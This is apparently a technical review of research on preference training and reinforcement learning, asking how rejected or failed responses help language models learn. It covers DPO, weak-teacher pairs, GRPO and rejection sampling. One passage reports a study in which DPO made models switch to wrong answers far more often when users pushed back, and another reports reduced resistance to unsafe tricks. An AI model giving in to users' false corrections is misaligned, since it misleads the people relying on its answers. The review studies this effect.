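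A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues varied the gap and the quality of the chosen response separately. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses at roughly the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

They explain the pattern with a formula for where DPO ends up. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt follow a distribution $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$. If a pair contains responses $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. Fitting those odds with the DPO loss gives

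$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the dryer advice almost never appears among the chosen responses, this ratio is close to zero whether the advice makes up 20% or 40% of the rejected ones, so the exact mix of bad responses may not matter much. But the advice has to appear among the rejected responses sometimes, because training on a pair doesn't directly lower the probability of an answer the pair doesn't contain.

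Pan and colleagues also analysed a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes a new rejected response at each step. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on the chosen and rejected terms of the gradient barely changes. The rejected term then averages to almost zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient in reinforcement learning. The training is therefore roughly SFT on the chosen responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference model.

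The experimental results matched the theory. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8, and the two were within a point of each other on four other benchmarks. DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across both datasets, so the negatives may have helped a little. But the rejected responses in this setup were whatever the model wrote, and nobody judged them, so they added no outside information about what was wrong with the model's answers.

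### When both responses are bad

For their first test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The strongest remaining model was Vicuna-33B, an older model. They called the result UltraFeedback-Weak and used it to train two newer Llama models, which they scored on eight benchmarks.

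Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an average of 63.9. SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 57.8 and ended at 54.0 with SFT and 59.0 with DPO. The gains from DPO are small, and 0.6 points on one model wouldn't be convincing alone. The harm from SFT is much clearer. On IFEval, for example, the larger model fell from 78.2 to 59.9 with SFT and rose to 81.1 with DPO.

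In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues used a quality that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with these headings and treated more headings as better. They then trained the model on answers with fewer headings than it normally wrote.

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
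| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 over 3 | 6.1 |

No answer in the "3 over 2" data had more than three sections, yet the trained model made nearly every word a heading. The controls show that DPO alone doesn't cause this, since reversing the pairs reversed the effect and equal pairs had almost no effect. The model evidently learned to use more headings, but the pairs contained no information about how many would be too many.

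In a third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the chosen answers were only as good as what it already wrote. Its average score before training was 63.9. SFT on the chosen answers gave 62.7, DPO gave 64.3, and DPO with the pairs reversed gave 63.2.

#### What the comparison adds

Pan and colleagues' formula also explains these results. Suppose a model can recommend only blotting or bleach, and recommends blotting half the time. A weak model wrote the chosen answers and recommended blotting in 30% of them. An even weaker model wrote the rejected answers and recommended blotting in 20% of them. SFT on the chosen answers would lower the rate at which the first model recommends blotting from 50% to 30%.

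DPO uses the ratio of the odds of blotting among the chosen answers to the odds among the rejected ones. Blotting appears in 30% of the chosen answers (odds of 0.43) and 20% of the rejected ones (odds of 0.25), so the ratio is 1.7 in favour of blotting. With $\beta=1$, the model would end up recommending blotting 63% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$, more than 99% of the time. Without the rejected answers for comparison, we couldn't tell whether 30% is high or low.

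Pan and colleagues write that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. Their formula supports this when $\beta=1$ and the reference model generates the rejected responses, because the optimum is then exactly $\pi_w$. With a smaller $\beta$ or worse rejected responses, the optimum can be much better than the chosen responses or, as with the 81 headings, much worse.

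### Matching a stronger recipe

The developers of Tülu 3 built its preference data from the responses of strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues estimated that the judging cost about $10,000. In their own version, they kept the prompts but replaced the responses and the judge. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one, assuming that the larger model's response is usually better. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

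Here are the averages over 11 benchmarks. The second column gives the score of the model that wrote the chosen responses.

| Preference data | Chosen model | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several | 63.0 |

The first Qwen pair matched the original data, but the average score doesn't show how much the models' skills differed. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the maths benchmark MATH, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so some of the improvement could come from imitating a model that is better at maths. The last Qwen pair is clearer evidence, because Tülu gained 2.1 points even though the pair's chosen model scored 11.4 points below it on average.

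The pairs can also favor the less safe model. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After DPO on the two models' responses, Tülu's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. DPO on the original data also lowered the score, but to 79.1.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, a simple kind of yes-or-no classifier. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. A student trains to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a worse teacher. The argument runs as follows:

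1. When the teachers give the same label, the positive and negative updates cancel.
2. Averaged over all examples, the updates move the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's.
3. That difference points partly towards the correct direction, because the better teacher is closer to it. The rest is error.
4. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's.
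5. A short enough run therefore usually improves the student, even if it was already better than both teachers.

If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, a little over 2,000 dimensions is enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

The gain may be tiny, however. If all three sets of errors are exactly at right angles, the student in this example peaks at 80.2%. With endless training it would fall to 57%, below both teachers. SFT on the better teacher's labels would also help at first and peak higher, at 81.8%. So the theorem shows that contrast can work, but not why SFT did so much damage to the Llama models.

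Shared mistakes may be part of the explanation. If both teachers make the same error, it disappears from the difference between them, but SFT copies it. Two old chatbots probably have many weaknesses in common, such as ignoring part of an instruction.

### Did later models adopt the recipe?

The reasoning version of Olmo 3, a major open model, used preference pairs on 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that an early 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3 after its main SFT stage. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5 and hurt every benchmark, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Reinforcement learning then reached an average of 74.1 when it started from the DPO model, compared with 71.9 without DPO, though these figures come from single runs.

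Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) used the same two models, but it came out in July, the same month as the Delta Learning paper, so this looks more like parallel development than adoption.

For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers mixed 125,000 pairs of this kind with 125,000 pairs of responses from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and added 10,000 longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an unwanted side effect of the DPO stage. When the researchers objected to correct answers to factual questions, models switched to wrong ones 12% of the time before that stage and 32% after it.

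The data contained almost nothing that could directly teach a model to give in to a user's wrong correction. Only 11 examples involved a user making a factual correction, and the model didn't give in wrongly in any of them. But Qwen 3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from these two models, the rate of giving in reached 35%, and when they swapped chosen and rejected, it fell to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. So the rejected responses carried information that the chosen ones lacked, although in this case the model learned an unwanted behavior from it.

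*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with the recipe. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on judged responses from many models raised its score by 4.80 points on average. Training it on pairs from two fixed models lowered the score by 0.14, averaged over several choices of the two models. The paper attributes this to habits of the two models, such as length and formatting, that predict which response is chosen. Geng and colleagues had found that the recipe worked as well as the OLMo 2 data on the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, so its success seems to depend on the model being trained, the models that write the responses, and the tuning.

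Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Three of the four student models did better with these responses than with the single pairs, but the results were still well below those from the judged data.

### Is the chosen response better than what the model already writes?

The answer to this question explains most of the disagreement. SFT on the best responses in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback data nearly tripled Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score, which shows that those responses were far better chat answers than Tülu's own. Imitating them could achieve most of the improvement, so the rejected responses had little to add. In UltraFeedback-Weak, the chosen responses were worse than what the Llama models already wrote, so the models could improve only by learning from the comparison between chosen and rejected responses.

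Both situations appear in Pan and colleagues' table. SFT on the best responses left the IFEval score almost unchanged (74.3 to 74.1), so imitation apparently had little to add there. Every DPO run improved the score, including the one that preferred low-quality responses to the worst ones. The quality of the chosen response had a very large effect on AlpacaEval 2, but raising it from low to best added only 1.1 points on GSM8K.

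Geng and colleagues found the same division when they built 21 datasets from seven Qwen 2.5 models. SFT helped only if the model that generated the responses was stronger than Tülu. DPO also helped when that model was weaker, and its gains levelled off once the chosen responses were about as good as Tülu's own. Performance also rose with the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off.

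Training on two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the negative update pushed Tülu away from answers that were better than its own. In that case, a developer might do better to imitate the rejected responses than to train against them.

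For Olmo 3, SFT on the chosen responses, written by Qwen 3 32B, harmed the student even though Qwen averaged 83.2 on the benchmarks, 13 points above the student. The developers guess that the student had already learned from better examples in its main SFT stage. A higher benchmark score for the model that wrote the responses therefore doesn't guarantee that imitating them will help. A trial run of SFT on the chosen responses would test this more directly.

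### Which rejected responses teach the most?

#### Near misses

A near miss is a wrong answer that looks right. "Wash it in hot water" is a near miss for the wine question, while "Paris" is irrelevant. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, report that models learn more from near misses than from random errors, and that at one stage of training a negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as a positive one.

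Their setting is quite different from DPO. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral 7B on multiple-choice science questions, one on correct answers and the other on wrong ones. To answer a test question, they computed each option's log-likelihood under both versions and picked the option with the largest difference.

The original model got 60.0% of questions right, and the version trained on correct answers got 66.3%. Combining the two versions gave 81.2%. Most of the gain came early, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The tenfold claim is based on this difference and applies only to a phase of a few hundred examples.

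The experiment contains no negative update, because both versions learn by ordinary SFT. The combination can't easily generate text, so it is more like a reward model than a chatbot. The result is good evidence that wrong answers help in judging answers, but it doesn't show that lowering the probability of wrong answers makes a model write better ones.

Hamdan and Yuret also compared three kinds of wrong answer. Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other science questions and then by text from an unrelated test. Even the unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70%. Perhaps some options score well because they are common phrases, and subtracting the second version's score corrects for this. If so, part of the benefit does not come from learning about mistakes.

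Their analysis does support one argument for negative examples. Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly reduced the likelihood of the most plausible wrong answer. The version trained on wrong answers showed a much larger gap in likelihood between the two.

Rejected responses that are near misses carry a greater risk of likelihood displacement because they may closely resemble the chosen one. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that models learned more from pairs with more clearly contrasting responses. They created such pairs by having a stronger model revise a weaker answer, so that most of the changes were improvements.

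#### Plausible but wrong reasoning

For reasoning, a near miss might be a fluent solution with a wrong step. The developers of Olmo 3 filtered the chosen responses but deliberately left incorrect ones among the rejected, since a wrong solution might provide a useful contrast. Geng and colleagues found several kinds of difference in their own Qwen pairs. In some maths and coding pairs, only the chosen answer was correct. In others, the chosen response worked through the problem while the rejected one just stated an answer.

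Preference training can help even when the chosen answer is wrong. Geng and colleagues cite *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), in which both answers in each pair were wrong but the chosen one was closer to the truth. Training on these pairs improved models on some tasks, including a knowledge puzzle and writing biographies. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers would have taught the models to write wrong answers.

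#### Choosing by reward

The lowest-scoring response isn't always the best one to reject. Pan and colleagues cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who used the best of several samples as the chosen response and got similar results whether the rejected response was the worst sample or one picked at random from the rest.

When many responses are sampled for a prompt, the lowest-scoring one can be a poor choice for the rejected response. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues found that pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest made DPO perform worse as the number of samples grew. They then chose responses at seven points along the range of rewards and tried all 21 possible pairings on four models. The best results came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean reward.

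If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 25 to 30 is about 2 below, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. Responses far more than two standard deviations below the mean are likely to be rare failures, such as endless repetition.

The source of a rejected response can matter more than its score. When Pan and colleagues mixed in on-policy rejected responses for 10% of the data, with chosen responses of the same average quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, though TruthfulQA fell by about two points. No choice of rejected score changed the AlpacaEval 2 score as much.

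#### Many negatives for one positive

A developer with one good answer per prompt can easily generate many worse ones. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses an SFT answer as the chosen response and has the model write many alternatives. An embedding model, which measures how similar texts are in meaning, removes the alternatives closest to the chosen answer, and DPO treats the rest as rejected. This method, called Self-Contrast, beat both SFT and standard DPO on three datasets, and its results kept improving as the number of negatives grew.

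A simple calculation suggests that extra rejected responses can reduce the variance of an update only up to a point. Suppose the positive and negative parts of the update each have one unit of variance when there is one rejected response. Averaging over $k$ rejected responses reduces the total from 2 to $1+1/k$, which is 1.25 with four and 1.06 with sixteen. Even an unlimited number of rejected responses would only halve the variance, and doubling the number of complete pairs would do the same.

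Self-Contrast needs no judge because it assumes that the SFT answer is better than nearly anything the model writes. Its similarity filter keeps good responses that resemble the SFT answer from being used as negatives, but it also removes the flawed responses most similar to it. The remaining negatives may be easy ones, and in Hu and colleagues' recommendation experiments, too many easy negatives eventually made accuracy collapse.

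## What do tasks with checkable answers show?

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a reward model decided which response was better, so a contrastive loss could raise a model's score by amplifying the style the judge favors. A program that compares the final answer with a known one largely avoids this problem, because a correct solution gets the same mark regardless of its length or formatting. Mathematics and programming therefore offer a cleaner test of negative updates than chat does.

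Checkable answers also make it easier to separate successes from failures. Training against a reward model usually involves subtracting a batch's average score from each response's score. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that the same response can then count as good in a weak batch and bad in a strong one. With a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer never falls below the average, so researchers can split training into its positive and negative updates and try each alone.

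The results may not carry over to preferences, because a rejected piece of laundry advice, unlike a wrong sum, may be perfectly usable. Varied answers are also more valuable when a checker can pick the one right answer out of a hundred attempts than when someone asks a chatbot about a wine stain and reads a single reply.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one, usually with a checker. The weight on each answer, known as its advantage, is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

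$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Every token in the answer gets this weight, so training pushes up the tokens of above-average answers and pushes down those of below-average ones.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on that step.

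### How close successes alone can come

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 maths problems. In each round, each model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. The method RAFT fine-tuned the model on only the correct answers, while plain REINFORCE gave correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of −1.

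They also built RAFT++, an improved version of RAFT. Each batch is used for more than one training step, so after the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated model. RAFT++ corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, and it stops raising a token's probability once that ratio gets too high. PPO and GRPO use the same correction. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, in per cent.

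| Method | Penalises failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models without any negative updates. Iterative DPO, which regularly collects new pairs from the current model, scored only 48.8 on Qwen.

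Some negative updates did harm. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, plain REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four and raises none, so the freed probability goes to whatever answers the model already favors. In tests on Llama, dropping these problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. Dropping problems with four correct answers did little, and so did dividing rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO ignores both kinds of problem automatically, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filter accounts for most of its advantage over REINFORCE. REINFORCE with the same filter scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, level with GRPO.

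This could also explain why plain REINFORCE did better than RAFT on Qwen but worse on Llama. If every problem were as hard as the average benchmark question, all four answers would be wrong 57% of the time for the untrained Llama model and 34% of the time for Qwen.

The filter may not be the full explanation, though. Subtracting the group's mean also gives every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, but that change alone didn't improve the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point.

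RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of RAFT++'s output, a measure of how varied the answers are, had fallen much further than GRPO's. When Xiong and colleagues let token probabilities rise somewhat more in each round, entropy held steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training. RAFT++ therefore fell behind at least partly because its answers became less varied, and developers can also preserve variety without penalising failures.

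### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight newly sampled answers per problem. One run used only the correct answers and another used only the wrong ones. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem and computed pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
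|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The failures-only model never trained on a correct answer, yet its first attempts were nearly as good as those of PPO and GRPO, and its pass@256 on MATH was no lower than the original model's. Training on successes alone improved the first attempt but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. With as few as four attempts per problem, the successes-only model solved 81.6% of MATH, compared with 83.7% for the original model. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable, because one problem is worth 3.3 points.

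In theory, the two runs should have behaved alike, because changing the baseline doesn't change the average gradient on fresh samples. But in small batches, successes-only training strengthens whichever correct solution happens to appear more often. If a model uses two equally good methods, they appear equally often in only 27% of groups of eight answers. Failures-only training leaves both methods alone when neither fails.

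When the model answers wrongly, a negative update moves probability mainly to the most likely alternatives. This is the squeezing effect again, but here it mostly helps, because the penalised answers are ones the model actually gives, and the likely alternatives are often right when the model is already good at maths. The update also gets weaker as a token's probability approaches one, so it leaves the ordinary grammar of a wrong answer mostly unchanged.

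Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, using its "non-thinking" mode rather than its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length. Training only on failures raised the non-thinking mode's pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the thinking mode's 94.5%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training only on successes brought no improvement. It seems to have reinforced the way the model already answered, even though a better way was available.

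Performance declined when models trained only on failures for hundreds of steps, but it held steady when training also gave a small weight to successes. All the models came from the Qwen family, which is strong at maths before any reinforcement learning. Making mistakes less likely would help less in a model whose other likely answers are mostly wrong.

### Judging code

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found that training on successes alone did much worse. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to read two to five programs and pick the only one that passes every test, without running any of them. Training used 16 fresh answers per question and the same number of updates for each method.

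GRPO picked the right program more often than RAFT at every size, by about 12.6 percentage points. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.30%, close to the 32.08% expected from random guessing. Its training reward rose steadily, but the reward for larger RAFT models levelled off or fell, while GRPO's continued to rise. Even with voting over eight answers, RAFT models scored lower than GRPO models did with one.

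Lucky guesses plausibly explain the size of this gap. With two programs to choose from, careless reasoning leads to the right one half the time, and RAFT then trains on that reasoning as if it were sound. GRPO also trains against the same reasoning when the guess fails, so the updates roughly cancel over many answers. A model is much less likely to reach the right answer to an open maths problem by luck. But guessing doesn't fully explain the results, because when the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the tests, the largest RAFT model scored 65.2% and the largest GRPO model 66.8%, although guessing should be just as common there.

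Negative updates also became more important than fresh samples as the models grew. Offline DPO learned from rejected responses but not from fresh samples. At 1.5 billion parameters, it trailed GRPO by 23.3 points and did worse than guessing, largely because it often failed to give a readable verdict. At 14 billion, it trailed GRPO by only 6.7 points and beat RAFT. It also cost the least of the three at that size, about $7 per training step including the cost of building the dataset, compared with $13 for RAFT and $37 for GRPO.

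### A preregistered comparison

In autumn 2026, Chaudhry tested in *Is It RL or Data?* whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning can match GRPO when both methods get the same problems and checker. The problems were counting puzzles, such as taking the numbers from 7 to 32, keeping the multiples of 7, tripling them and adding the results.

Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 puzzles. For rejection sampling, the untrained model wrote 192 answers to each puzzle, and training made several passes over the correct ones. GRPO drew 19,200 answers over 300 steps, always from the current model. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each rejection-sampling run but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain a win for GRPO. The table gives accuracy on 300 test puzzles, averaged over three runs. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

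| Training puzzles | Rejection sampling | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 that the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Chaudhry registered the last comparison before training began and added the other two after seeing the test results. The last comparison gave GRPO more samples than rejection sampling (19,200 against 14,016), but GRPO's lead was about as large in the other two, where the numbers were equal. GRPO's longer answers hit the length limit more often, and cut-off answers counted as failures. If every cut-off answer had counted in favour of rejection sampling, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

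Most of GRPO's gain came from hard puzzles. The untrained model solved 29% of them, the rejection-sampling models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable at puzzles it already solved sometimes. When given 64 attempts per puzzle, the untrained model solved 98% of a 100-puzzle sample and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

Even with a checker, some of the improvement can be superficial. A control run used GRPO to reward the model just for stating a final answer, right or wrong. The average accuracy of its sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, but the accuracy of its most likely answer fell from 67.3% to 63.7%.

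#### How much of the lead comes from negatives?

The third set of puzzles tested Xiong and colleagues' explanation. It contained only puzzles that the model had solved in some of eight attempts and failed in others, which are the ones GRPO learns from. If GRPO's advantage came from ignoring the other puzzles, rejection sampling should have done better with this set than with the mixed set, but it scored 2.7 points lower. Chaudhry doesn't interpret the drop as harm, because running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

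In another experiment, rejection sampling ran for three rounds, each using fresh answers from the latest model. This raised its score from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. The remaining 7.7 points could come from negative updates, but GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used more samples, and had a higher learning rate.

The two methods also weight hard problems differently. Rejection sampling favours easy problems. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 puzzles were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers it trained on. GRPO's positive updates total 2.65 both for a puzzle the model solves once in eight attempts and for one it solves seven times. Song and colleagues made a similar correction in a positive-only method by dividing each success's weight by the pass rate. Chaudhry didn't test rejection sampling with this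 correction, so the experiment shows that GRPO beats one common positive-only method, but not that it beats all of them.

### What negative updates do to shared words

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, although most tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured how each token's probability changed after a single GRPO step. Nearly half the probabilities moved opposite to the direction implied by the answer's weight. Correct and wrong answers had about the same shares of tokens that rose and fell in probability. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers left the wrong answers out of the update.

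The explanation is that an update on one token also moves others. Cheng and colleagues estimate the effect from the last layer of the network. If the same token appears in two places, where the model gave it probabilities $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$, the influence of one occurrence on the other is roughly

$$\langle h_j,h_k\rangle\,(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the hidden embeddings at the two places. If both probabilities are 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.49. If both are 0.95, they multiply to 0.0025. Different tokens usually have little influence on each other.

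A phrase like "let us compute" may appear in both correct and wrong answers. GRPO then raises its probability in the correct answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, and these changes largely cancel. A step that appears mainly in correct answers keeps most of its increase. Changes to an opening step shared by correct and wrong answers cancel in the same way, but this account extends the effect to words anywhere in an answer.

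Training on correct answers strengthens common phrases, and without wrong answers nothing cancels that effect. In Cheng and colleagues' test, an update that used only correct answers mostly strengthened template and formatting tokens, while the full GRPO update shifted the emphasis towards words central to the reasoning. When the model continued a solution many times from the same point, it reached the right answer more often after tokens that GRPO had strengthened than after tokens it had weakened.

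These measurements cover single updates, so they don't show that a model trained on successes ends up reasoning worse. Full training runs give indirect support for that claim. When Cheng and colleagues put correct and wrong answers in separate mini-batches, so that the updates couldn't cancel within a step, training got substantially worse. When they kept each problem's answers together and balanced the correct and wrong ones, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. It rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but ordinary GRPO had collapsed during training on that model, which left more room for improvement.

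*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies positive and negative updates to different positions within an answer. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher is also given a reference solution, and the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The paper's method, CRPO, trains the student to match the teacher at only 30% of positions. At the rest, it pushes the student away from the teacher, on the theory that a teacher much more confident than the student is just following the reference. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, Qwen3-8B scored 44.7% with CRPO and 20.4% with ordinary self-distillation, which was also its score before training.

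This is weak evidence about rejected responses, since CRPO's negatives are positions in the model's own answers, not answers that a checker marked wrong. The GAIA comparison also changes both where the student imitates the teacher and whether it moves away from it at other positions. Wu and colleagues report that treating every position as positive lowered scores on all four of their search benchmarks. They describe this setting as ordinary self-distillation, but their formula gives a loss of zero when no position is negative, so it isn't clear what the drop measures.

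### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task can get worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO on maths, chemistry questions, tool use and a robot task, training dozens of versions with different settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal. Unlike SFT, GRPO penalises failures, so negative updates may explain the difference, as Lai and colleagues proposed the same year.

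Shenfeld and colleagues found that a better predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the model. For language models, it explained 71%.

The image task shows why the source of the answers matters. The network is given a handwritten digit, and any output digit of the same parity (even or odd) counts as correct. Suppose that for a 2 it gives a probability of 0.4 to "2", 0.1 to "4" and 0.5 to various odd digits. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the odd digits and rescale the rest to 0.8 and 0.2. The new distribution has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the original. If the network is instead trained on someone else's labels, and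 these are always "4", it has to move by $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, to be equally accurate.

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers aims at the first of these targets and uses no negative updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their network forgot even less after SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence than after reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

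They also separated the two candidate causes by testing four methods, one for each combination of on-policy or offline data with or without negative updates. The on-policy methods were GRPO, which penalises failures, and a version of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which doesn't. Both preserved old abilities better than the offline methods and stayed closer to the original model. The difference in forgetting therefore comes from on-policy data and doesn't require negative updates. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, where they credit on-policy data rather than the KL penalty or the way reinforcement learning computes its weights.

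### Why the results differ

GRPO's lead over training on successes alone ranges from almost nothing to more than twelve points. These are the figures for a single attempt:

| Task and model | Training problems | Source of the successes | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen 7B | 860,000 | New samples every round | 0.2 |
| Maths, Llama 3B | 860,000 | New samples every round | 0.8 |
| MATH, Qwen 7B | 7,500 | New samples every round | 2.2 |
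| Counting puzzles, Qwen 4B | 73 | Three rounds of samples | 7.7 |
| Counting puzzles, Qwen 4B | 73 | One round of samples | 10.9 |
| Judging code, 1.5B to 14B | 50,000 | New samples throughout | About 12.6 |

Except on the code task, the lead grows as the successes get staler and the problems fewer. With 1,024 problems per round, Xiong and colleagues had enough for about 840 rounds without repeats, while Zhu and colleagues had enough for about seven. When problems repeat, a model trained only on successes has more chances to settle on one solution. The studies also differ in their models and tests, so the table can't separate the effect of staler successes from that of fewer problems.

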